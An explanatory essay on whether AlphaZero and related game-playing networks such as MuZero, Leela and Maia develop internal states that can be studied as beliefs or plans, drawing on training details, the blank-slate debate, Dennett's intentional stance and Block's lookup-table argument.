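# Whether AlphaZero and similar game-playing systems develop internal states that can be studied as mental states

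## The question and the background it needs

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go by playing against itself. The London company DeepMind announced it in 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game and a general learning procedure, but no criteria for judging positions. Within 24 hours of training, it played all three games at a superhuman level and beat a champion program in each. Whatever it uses to tell good positions from bad ones developed during training, inside a neural network, which is a large calculation with millions of adjustable numbers.

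Chess commentators like to say that AlphaZero "sees" a threat or "wants" open lines for its bishops. This may be only a convenient way to talk about a strong opponent, or it may be roughly true, if the program contains states that carry information about the game and guide its moves somewhat as beliefs, desires and plans guide a person's actions. Researchers can record and change any number inside the network, so experiments can address part of the question. The rest is philosophical, because it depends on what a state must do to count as a belief or a plan.

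### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

The question hardly arose for earlier chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 special-purpose chips. According to slides from Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, the chip's design aims included using every evaluation term (a rule that scores one feature of a position, such as the safety of the king) found in chess books and adding terms for every known weakness of computer play.

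Programs of this type then add the scores up. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes the usual method. Programmers choose a list of features φ(s) of a position s, among them material (which pieces each side has), pawn structure and king safety. Each feature gets a weight w, and the raw evaluation is the weighted sum v = φ(s) · w. Automatic tuning sets some of the weights, but programmers decide which feature each weight applies to. We can therefore point to where such a program stores its knowledge of king safety.

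AlphaZero uses a neural network whose weights were set by training alone. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero made up for searching fewer positions by using its network to direct the search towards the most promising moves. The comparison suggests that much of AlphaZero's skill lies in what the network computes about a single position, although positions per second are a poor measure of total computation, since one pass through a large network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's evaluations.

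What, if anything, did AlphaZero come to know? McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) start from nearly the same question in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They chose AlphaZero because it never saw a human game. Other researchers had already found human-like concepts inside neural networks, but those networks had learned from human text or from pictures that people had sorted into categories, so the concepts might have come from the data.

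The contrast with Deep Blue is easily overstated. Writing in MIT Technology Review (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett granted that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analytical work for it, but he replied that Kasparov too had inherited hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess analysis from players, coaches and books. Knowledge can still be knowledge when someone else worked it out. Dennett also did not think that mechanical parts rule out real chess-playing, and asked, "what do neurons know about chess?" If Dennett is right, the lack of a human teacher does not strengthen the case that AlphaZero's states are mental, and the simple arithmetic that produces them does not weaken it. Self-play does change the evidence, however. A king-safety term in Deep Blue reflects its programmers' choices, but if something like king safety turned up in AlphaZero's network, it would show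 what a learning system comes to compute when it has only the game to learn from.

### One chess position inside the network

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes neural networks as systems that learn a task from data instead of following explicitly programmed rules. This description applies equally well to networks that play chess.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move, and White can checkmate by moving the rook to e8, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

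The network receives this position as a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers. Twelve of the grids show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. The grid for White's rooks, for example, has a 1 on e1 and a 0 on the other 63 squares. Further grids give castling rights, repetitions, move counts and the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119 grids, or 7,616 numbers. None of these numbers represents "the black king has no escape" or "White is winning", so the network has to compute such facts if it is to use them.

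It does so in layers. A layer is one stage of the calculation: it takes in the numbers from the stage before and puts out new ones. In the chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied there are 20 layers, and each puts out 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board. These numbers are the network's activations, and a layer's activations together form a vector. From the second layer on, each follows the same formula:

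z(l) = ReLU( z(l−1) + g( z(l−1) ) )

Here z(l) is the vector of activations at layer l. The function g twice multiplies activations from neighbouring squares by the layer's weights and sums the results, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Because the formula adds to z(l−1), each layer modifies the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. Each neighbourhood is only three squares by three, so information about the rook on e1 takes several layers to reach e8 at the other end of the board, and the early layers cannot detect the mate.

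The network produces two outputs after its last layer, a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for every possible move. The network encodes each move as a starting square plus a way of moving, so the mating rook move in the example is the entry for "start on e1, go seven squares up the board". The value is a prediction of the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the example, a well-trained network should put nearly all its probability on the rook move and give a value close to 1.

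The network's weights start out random, so before training its output is noise. Over many millions of positions, training compares the network's outputs with targets, which in AlphaZero's case come from its own games, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations differ with every position. Any general knowledge of chess the network has must therefore lie in the weights, while anything like a belief that a particular king is in trouble would have to be a pattern of activations.

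The training objective, predicting moves and results, doesn't determine how the network makes its predictions, so that remains to be found out. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models. They call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system trained to predict the next word does nothing but predict words, because this mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a complete account of it. In the chess example, a network could arrive at the rook move by matching a familiar pattern, an open file leading to a king behind three unmoved pawns. It could also work out in some way what Black can do once the rook lands on e8. Either method reduces the training error, and both give the same move in this position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) frame their research around these two possibilities,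 that a network has learned to look ahead or that it relies on a large collection of simple heuristics.

The same choice explains why it matters whether an experiment studies the network alone. AlphaZero's engine, meaning the whole playing system, chooses moves by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations under the network's guidance. Programmers built this look-ahead into the engine, so finding it there would not be a discovery. McGrath and colleagues and Jenner and colleagues both study the network without the search.

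### Three senses of "mental state"

People who disagree about whether a machine has beliefs often mean different things by "belief." *What does it mean to have a mind?*, an essay by pauldfr on the psychology of AI systems, offers a helpful division.

In the weakest sense, saying that something has a mental state is just a useful way of talking. Drivers say that a car doesn't "want" to start without believing that it has desires. Similarly, a commentator who says that a chess engine wants to trade queens may predict its next moves quite well without claiming anything about its internal workings. This kind of talk works for Deep Blue as well as for AlphaZero, and watching the games is enough to justify it. The essay's term for these is "as-if" mental states.

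A philosopher who replied to the essay objects to that name. On the rival view, "objective interpretationism", beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of a system's behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist because the best theory of geology does. Nothing further has to be true of the system's internal structure. If that is correct, AlphaZero could have real beliefs whatever its layers contain, and experiments on its activations could show how it comes to have them but not whether it has them.

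In the second, more demanding sense, a functional mental state is an identifiable state of the system that carries information and helps explain what the system does, and it counts as mental because of that role. The essay's example, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is an observer who tries to predict where a stranger in an airport will be tomorrow. The observer has no hope of doing this by tracking the stranger's atoms, but only needs to know that the stranger intends to fly to Tokyo, and that intention seems to cause the trip. In a chess network, the counterpart might be a pattern of activations that appears when the enemy king has few squares to move to, and that changes the network's move when an experimenter alters it.

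The network's value output nearly meets this description, because it carries information about who is likely to win and the search uses it. But DeepMind's programmers created that output and chose what it should predict, much as Deep Blue's designers chose the terms in its evaluation function. The states between input and output, which nobody specified, are the harder and more interesting cases.

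In the third sense, a mental state is conscious if it feels like something to be in it. The experiments on game-playing systems do not bear on this, because they measure what information an observer can read from the activations and how the output changes when someone interferes with them. In people, functions of this kind seem to occur without conscious experience in some cases. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing and yet find their way around obstacles by sight, a condition known as blindsight, though some researchers think these patients have very faint conscious vision. Scientists do not agree on what makes a functional state conscious, even in humans. Someone who holds that consciousness is just the right sort of computation will take more interest in what a network computes, but must still say which sort is the right one, and the chess and Sokoban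 experiments do not test any answer to that. The question about AlphaZero therefore concerns only the first two senses.

### The systems

Most of the evidence comes from a few related programs. They differ in what they learned from, which affects how far a finding about one applies to the others.

- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, learned first from records of human games and then from self-play, that is, from games against itself.
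- AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play alone.
- Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess, and its training games come from self-play too.
- KataGo, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced, is a Go program that learns only from self-play but includes some techniques specific to Go.
- Maia, the work of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, and their co-authors, is an AlphaZero-style network that learned from human online games to predict, without any search, which move a person of a given strength will play.
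- DRC (short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), from Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, is an agent that learned by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and reward, to solve Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes onto target squares.

Strictly speaking, "AlphaZero" is the name of a method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026). McGrath and colleagues studied chess networks from training runs of a million steps, compared with 700,000 in the original work. A result about "AlphaZero's concepts" therefore applies to particular chess networks.

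The phrase "trained by self-play" needs a qualification for Leela. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) train a recent design on stored games that the engine had played against itself. The network learns to predict the results of those games and the moves that the search favoured. It uses no human games, but it does not improve by playing games of its own. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined also differs from AlphaZero's in being a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It handles each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model handles a word. Without any search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, where the average player was at about 1500 in 2020. The network itself therefore has plenty of skill to explain, though an explanation that holds for Leela may not hold for AlphaZero.

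Maia is useful mainly as a comparison with AlphaZero. It consists of nine networks, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each learned to match people's moves, including their mistakes. A human concept found in Maia would most likely have come from the players. AlphaZero's training, which used no human games, rules out that explanation.

DRC is unlike the other five, and it may be the most informative of the six for questions about planning. AlphaZero is also trained by reinforcement learning, but a hand-written search is part of its training from the first game. Guez and colleagues gave DRC no search procedure and no model of how Sokoban works. It does have a memory that lasts from one move to the next, and it runs through its layers several times before each move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether such an agent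 really plans or has only learned complicated heuristics that look like planning from outside. If it does plan, it must have learned to do so in training.

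## How AlphaZero learns and what is built into it

AlphaZero trains by repeating a cycle. It plays games against itself, using search to pick each move. The network learns from these games to predict how likely the search is to choose each move and how the game will end. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. Programmers wrote some parts of this cycle, and training produced the rest.

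### One training cycle

For a position s, the network computes (p, v) = f(s), where p is the policy and v is the value. The engine chooses its move by running MCTS rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability in p. MCTS builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. In training, each search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows moves from the root until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then includes the new value in the average for every move on the path back to the root, reversing its sign where the opponent was to move.

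The search keeps three numbers for each move: P, the probability that the policy gives it; N, the number of simulations that have gone through it; and Q, the average value that those simulations brought back. Silver and colleagues describe the selection rule in words, as a preference for moves with few visits, high probability and high value. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give a formula for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which took over most of AlphaZero's search. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest score:

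Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1.5. Move A has a P of 0.6, a Q of 0.1 and 8 visits, and move B has a P of 0.3, a Q of 0.2 and 1 visit. ΣN is 9, and its square root is 3.

- Move A: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.4
- Move B: 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.875

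The search explores B, although the policy gave A twice the probability. If this simulation returns −0.4, B's average drops to −0.1 and its score to about 0.37. A scores about 0.42, so the next simulation explores A. If the simulation returns 0.2 again, B scores about 0.67 and the next simulation explores B again. The search can therefore favor a move to which the policy gave a lower probability, but only if the values of positions further down the tree support it.

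After the search, the engine converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. If B has 560 of the 800 visits, A has 200 and the other moves share 40, then π is 0.70 for B, 0.25 for A and 0.05 for the rest combined. In self-play the engine draws its move at random from π, which keeps the games varied. The programmers also add random noise to P at the root so that the search sometimes tries moves with a low probability in P. In matches the engine plays the most visited move.

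When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, on the same scale as the value, with 0 for a draw. Each position in the game now comes with two targets, π for the policy and z for the value. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c′‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The term −π · log p, known as the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π. The last term is regularisation, a small penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting chance features of particular games. Its constant c′ is unrelated to the c in the search. In the example, if the policy gave 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to a single remaining move, the cross-entropy is about 1.09, compared with about 0.75 if p matched π. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared term is 0.81.

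For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for nine hours and 44 million games, updating the weights 700,000 times with 4,096 positions each time. The engine overtook Stockfish after about four hours. It won 28 games of their 100-game match, 25 of them with the white pieces. In shogi it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, that had trained for three days. These are results for the whole engine, with a minute of search per move, so they do not show how much of the skill is in the network.

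### How search could end up in the network

The loss trains the network to match π, which takes hundreds of passes through the network to produce, with p, which takes one. Once the policy improves, the next search starts from better guesses and can use its simulations on better lines. This improves π, which gives p a new target. Over many cycles, the policy may absorb the results of searches that relied on the results of earlier ones.

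*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero and reported that it still played Atari video games well when its search was cut to a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy alone. The paper suggests that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". But this doesn't show that the policy searches internally, since a network that only matched familiar patterns could arrive at the same moves.

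Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a formal account of this process. Let h(θ) be the function that a network with weights θ computes. Let P be a slower procedure that can run the network as often as it likes but cannot look inside it or change its weights. (This P has nothing to do with the probability in the search formula.) A network with different weights θ′ internalizes the procedure if it meets two conditions:

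- h(θ′)(x) = P(h(θ))(x) for every input x
- the new network takes less time than the procedure on every input

When the definition is applied to AlphaGo Zero, P is a program that takes a position, runs the tree search, draws a move, advances the board and repeats until the game is over. It returns the search's move probabilities for the original position and whether the player to move there went on to win. AlphaGo Zero is trained toward weights that let the network give these same outputs in one pass, for all positions that come up during a game.

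A trained network is unlikely to meet this definition exactly. Self-play covers a tiny part of all possible positions, and because the engine draws its moves at random, the value can at best predict the average result. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore add a looser version, in which the expected losses of the network and the procedure differ by at most a small amount ε over some distribution of inputs. AlphaZero could fit this version if the distribution consists of positions from its own games.

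Both definitions concern only the network's answers and the time taken, so they allow any method of arriving at those answers. In one of the paper's examples, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted the weights in a sum of board features until the sum matched the result of a short search. This also counts as internalization under the definition. But a weighted sum of features of the present board has no intermediate steps that could represent a later move, so nobody would say that it looks ahead.

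The paper's experiments give some idea of what kind of solution training finds. Tsilivis and colleagues gave small transformers a counting task in which they start from a number and add as many as 25 more, one at a time, with the total wrapping around at n as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Networks trained only on the final answers failed to learn the task, but those that trained on all the intermediate totals and wrote them out when answering succeeded. When the researchers gradually removed the totals from the training data, many networks learned to give the final answer directly.

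The networks that answered directly seem to have found shortcuts that handle many steps in parallel, rather than moving the written steps into their layers, one step per layer. Some networks with a single layer managed the task, and for a fixed number of weights, wider networks did better than deeper ones. The shortcuts were less reliable on number sequences from a different distribution, where these networks failed far more often than those that wrote out the steps.

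This result may not carry over to chess, because the counting networks were trained with the intermediate steps before these were removed, whereas AlphaZero's network is never trained on the search tree, only on its final visit counts. If anything, this makes the network less likely to copy the search step by step. Still, learning from a slow procedure may let a network learn things it could not learn alone. In a second task, the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of the input digits contains an odd number of ones. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn this task with intermediate steps and then do it without them, although learning it from the answers alone is computationally hard. Training on the search's targets might similarly teach AlphaZero's network things that game results alone would not, but nobody has proved this for chess.

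### What programmers wrote and what training produced

AlphaZero's hand-written parts are these:

- The rules of the game. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to detect the end of the game and to score it. The engine also uses them to set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the network does not have to learn which moves are legal.
- The search, including the selection formula, the averaging of values and the noise at the root, which programmers scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.
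- The encoding of positions and moves. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. The chess policy has 4,672 entries, 73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares.
- The architecture, which means the number and type of layers, the three-by-three neighbourhoods and the two outputs.
- The training procedure, including the loss and a rule that scores very long chess and shogi games as draws.

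Training produces only the weights. Programmers did not give AlphaZero piece values, an opening book or a table of solved endgames, all of which Stockfish had. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played each of the twelve most common human openings frequently at some point during self-play training. This is good evidence that the system as a whole rediscovered some human chess knowledge, but it chose those openings using search, so we cannot credit the network alone.

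### The dispute over the blank slate

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", the old image of a mind that owes all its knowledge to experience. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this is overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

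Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus argues that *a*, *r* and *k* are all nonzero in AlphaGo and its successors. Programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the board structure. They also chose convolution, a layer design that applies the same weights to each small neighbourhood of the board, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to another.

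Marcus supports this by comparing AlphaGo with DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games, which had much less built in. It had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific input beyond the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus assumes that this program could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo owes part of its strength to its extra innate structure. The assumption is plausible, but Marcus offers no test of it and only suspects that DeepMind tried and failed. Marcus also argues that AlphaZero's built-in parts are narrower than a person's. People can learn a new game or play on a board of another size without starting over, and they are surely not born with the rules of Go.

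Some of the details Marcus cites are weaker evidence of human tailoring than he suggests. AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected positions because the Go board is symmetrical. Marcus takes the absence of this trick from AlphaZero's chess experiments as a sign of tailoring, but Silver and colleagues dropped it for all three games, and used the same architecture and nearly all the same settings for each. They also say that convolution suits chess less well than Go, because pawns behave differently on different ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A design that suits chess rather badly can't contain much hidden knowledge of the game. Marcus has a stronger case about the search and the rules, because without them AlphaZero as described could not have generated any training targets for its policy.

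The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who debated Marcus in 2017, takes nearly the opposite view. Marcus had proposed ten things that AI systems might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's best-known work was on convolution, which is a way of building knowledge into a network.

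In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) argues that hardly anyone ever believed in a mind without structure, since such a mind could learn no more from experience than a slab of stone could. Locke and Hume, the philosophers best known for the blank slate, allowed for a good deal of innate machinery. Buckner thinks the useful question in this debate is whether a system starts with knowledge of its subject or with general capacities for acquiring it.

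By that standard, AlphaZero is a mixed case. The rules are knowledge of the game, though only what any beginner is told before a first game. The tree search is more general, since it works for any game of this type once someone supplies the rules, but it is still a ready-made method of reasoning about moves and replies, and people probably have to learn theirs. So Marcus is right about the engine. The case against the network is much weaker, because it contains no tree search and nobody told it what makes a position good. Its designers gave it only a board-shaped layout, a distinction between its own side and the opponent's, and two outputs to produce.

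### MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules at every step, to know what the board looks like after a move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, does without them in its search. It has three learned functions:

- An encoder h turns the observed position into a vector, the hidden state s⁰ = h(position).
- A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes the next hidden state and an immediate reward: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
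- A prediction function f computes a policy and a value from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

In the position where the rook on e1 can give mate, AlphaZero's code moves the rook to e8 and applies the rules to establish that the game is over. MuZero instead computes a new vector from the vector for the current position and the encoding of the rook move. Nothing in the program checks that the new vector describes a board with a rook on e8. In training, MuZero computes five moves ahead in this way along a game it has played, then compares its predicted policies, values and rewards with the results of its search and what happened at each of those moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues put no other requirement on these vectors, which they call hidden states, and say the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

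With a learned model instead of the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its model of Go still worked well in ten-second searches, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. The same algorithm set new records on Atari games. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, MuZero also stops using illegal moves after some training. However, the real games it learns from still follow the rules, and the tree search is still hand-written.

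Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero counts against that forecast because it played both with less built-in knowledge of the games than AlphaZero had. But it kept the tree search, the component that Marcus had stressed most.

The dynamics function is the interesting part for the question of mental states. A learned state that represents the position after a possible move, and that the system uses to choose a move, would be a good candidate for something like a belief about what would happen. It is less clear that MuZero's hidden states fit this description, because training only requires the model to be "value-equivalent", meaning that it predicts the right rewards and values whether or not its states correspond to real positions.

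He and colleagues tested how far MuZero meets even this requirement. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave. Predictions over one or two steps were almost perfect, but the errors grew with every further step, even for actions the agent would choose. The errors were larger still for actions it would rarely choose, which suggests that the model predicts the consequences of the agent's usual actions much better than those of other actions.

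They then made the search rely more on the model by replacing the value predictions with random continuations played out inside it. In some runs they also removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. Without that guidance, search with the learned model did moderately well at balancing the pole and failed completely at the other two tasks. With it, search did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. He and colleagues conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is reliable. They speculate that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to compute its policy and value, and less by letting it really explore alternatives.

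These results come from control tasks and a video game, and MuZero seems to do better on board games. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero systems on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions and remained accurate for several imagined moves, but many were blurred after twenty. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often disappeared. Guei and colleagues infer that the dynamics function had effectively learned the rules of the board games, because the decoded positions tracked the real games.

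That inference needs caution. The decoder was part of the training, which encouraged these systems to keep a recoverable picture of the board. Ordinary MuZero is not trained this way. The extra training did not hurt play (in Go, the version with a decoder was about 89 rating points stronger), so a readable model is compatible with good play, but this doesn't show that MuZero forms such a model without a decoder. Following the real game broadly is also an easier test than getting every capture right. Guei and colleagues found that the search makes up for many of the model's errors, although very large searches could still weaken play. MuZero can therefore play well even where its model is poor, so we can't judge the model by the quality of the play.

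### Where to look for acquired cognition

If AlphaZero finds a forced mate ten moves deep, the network may have only picked out likely moves and evaluated the resulting positions one at a time, while hand-written code searched ahead. Such a search might still be a kind of thinking, but one that the programmers designed. Anything like a belief or a plan that AlphaZero learned has to be in the network.

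Some of what an experimenter finds in AlphaZero's activations will be unsurprising. Activations that belong to the square e8 and carry information about e8 reflect the board-shaped architecture, and the input already separates "my pieces" from "your pieces". A state that tracks whether a king can escape, or where a piece will stand two moves from now, would be more surprising because no one built it in.

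## What would make an internal state a mental state

Daniel Dennett, whose defence of Deep Blue came up earlier, held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them. He called this treatment the intentional stance. On this influential view, we can find out whether AlphaZero has beliefs without looking inside it. *The Intentional Stance*, an online introduction to the idea, explains it with a computer running a chess program. An engineer may take the physical stance and think about the electronics of the computer's chips, or take the design stance and think about how its program works. Someone playing against it will get little help from either, and does better to ask what the machine wants and what reply it expects.

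Dennett took an example from the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the rival's play, because opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but it contained no instruction to bring the queen out early. Those moves resulted from all its parts working together. If predictive success is enough for belief, the program did think it should get its queen out early, even though that thought was not written anywhere in its code.

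By this standard AlphaZero has beliefs, and so do Stockfish and Deep Blue. Dennett thought human beliefs have the same status, since we attribute them to one another to make sense of what people do. According to the online introduction, this means there need not be real beliefs behind these attributions, in machines or in people, while the objective interpretationist from the first section would call the beliefs real. On either reading, how a system chooses its moves doesn't affect whether we can attribute beliefs to it.

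### A player that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's contributions make sense. The list is extremely long but finite, because a person can type only so much in that time. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the questioner answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

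Chess already has machines of this kind. Endgame tables give the result of best play for every position with up to seven pieces, and a program that consults them plays those endings perfectly without judging anything. A table for the whole game would be far too large to build, but Block's argument requires only that one be possible in principle. An opponent could take the intentional stance towards such a table with complete success.

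Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even if their parents worked hard to produce it. The lookup table differs because people wrote its replies one by one. Nobody wrote down AlphaZero's moves, so Block's complaint about the table does not apply to it.

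Another critic might say that Block has redefined "intelligent", since we normally call people intelligent because of what they can do. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. He looks like a genius until we learn his method. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that Block's table falls short in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. To defend that claim, one has to find something the table would do differently from a thinker, but Block designed it so that nothing in the hour's conversation would reveal a difference.

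Block concludes only that one kind of inner process rules out intelligence. He doesn't specify which kinds are good enough, and he admits to having no account of the "richness" that the table lacks. He also allows that Martians could be intelligent with inner workings quite unlike ours, so a network's being unlike a brain doesn't count against it.

### An attacked queen

A complete chess table has a separate entry for each position, and nothing in it marks the feature shared by all positions in which White's queen is under attack. A network could work differently. Suppose researchers find a direction in the activation space of one layer that is active mostly when the player to move has a queen under attack. If z is the layer's vector of activations and d is a unit vector in that direction, then d · z measures how strongly the activations point that way, and the direction is active when d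 · z exceeds some threshold. This example is hypothetical, but researchers do look for chess concepts in this form.

Suppose also that a game begins 1. e4 e5 2. d4 exd4 3. Qxd4. Black can attack White's queen on d4 by moving a knight to c6 or a pawn to c5. Moving the knight to a6 instead would not attack the queen. After the knight moves to c6, the direction becomes active and the network ranks moving the queen to safety above other moves. Does the network believe that its queen is in danger?

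### What tests of behaviour can establish

Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that watching a network play will not settle whether its internal states are mental states. The paper criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers gave the language model GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, or a crow bends a straw to fish out food, we infer intelligence partly because we know that their brains resemble ours and that we share an evolutionary history with them. We have no such background knowledge about a neural network. Grzankowski also worries that a system can mimic intelligent behaviour using an unintelligent method.

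For example, when the language model GPT-2 Small is given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, it correctly completes the sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that it identifies the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Nothing in this procedure concerns giving, or the fact that people seldom give things to themselves. Grzankowski considers this pattern matching rather than linguistic competence, and nobody could have told that from the answer alone.

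Psychologists, however, have studied human minds for 150 years mostly without looking inside the brain. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, argue that psychologists' methods also work on machines, provided that researchers run experiments that test an explanation under conditions in which its rivals predict different results. Measuring performance alone is not enough, because a system may perform well for reasons unrelated to its designers' theory.

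One example is PilotNet, a steering network for self-driving cars. Its developers' analysis picked out certain contours on the ground in the camera images, and they suspected that the network steered by them. To test this, they shifted only the contours, then only the rest of the image, then all of it. Shifting the contours changed the steering about as much as shifting everything, while shifting the rest changed it very little. If the contours had merely accompanied the real cue, shifting them alone should have had little effect.

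The three Black moves allow the same kind of test on the chess network. The network moves its queen after the knight goes to c6, but it might do so whenever the queen stands in the middle of the board. The knight move to a6 tests this, because it leaves the queen on the same square with nothing attacking it. If the network is instead reacting to a knight on c6, it should ignore the pawn on c5. It might also have learned the standard reply to a common opening, which researchers can check with positions that hardly ever arise in play. If the network responds correctly in all these cases, the attack itself is the best explanation of its moves.

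Experiments of this type exposed Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators varied who asked the questions and found that Hans did well only if the questioner knew the answer, which suggested that he was reading people's unintended cues. Grzankowski also tells this story and grants that better observation of behaviour solved the case. Behavioural tests can therefore establish what a system responds to and rule out many simple tricks, but they can't show whether one internal state handles all attacks on the queen or whether hundreds of unrelated rules do. Taylor and Taylor themselves want research to end with a change to the machine, because if the theory of its workings is right, altering the supposed cause should alter the behaviour.

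### Conditions on a representation

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. Cognitive scientists posit them to explain how the system manages a task. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for one thing to stand for another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) collects five conditions from their theories: carrying information, causing behaviour, taking part in reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and having been selected. It argues that language models meet all five to some degree. None of these conditions is specific to language, so a chess network can be tested against them too.

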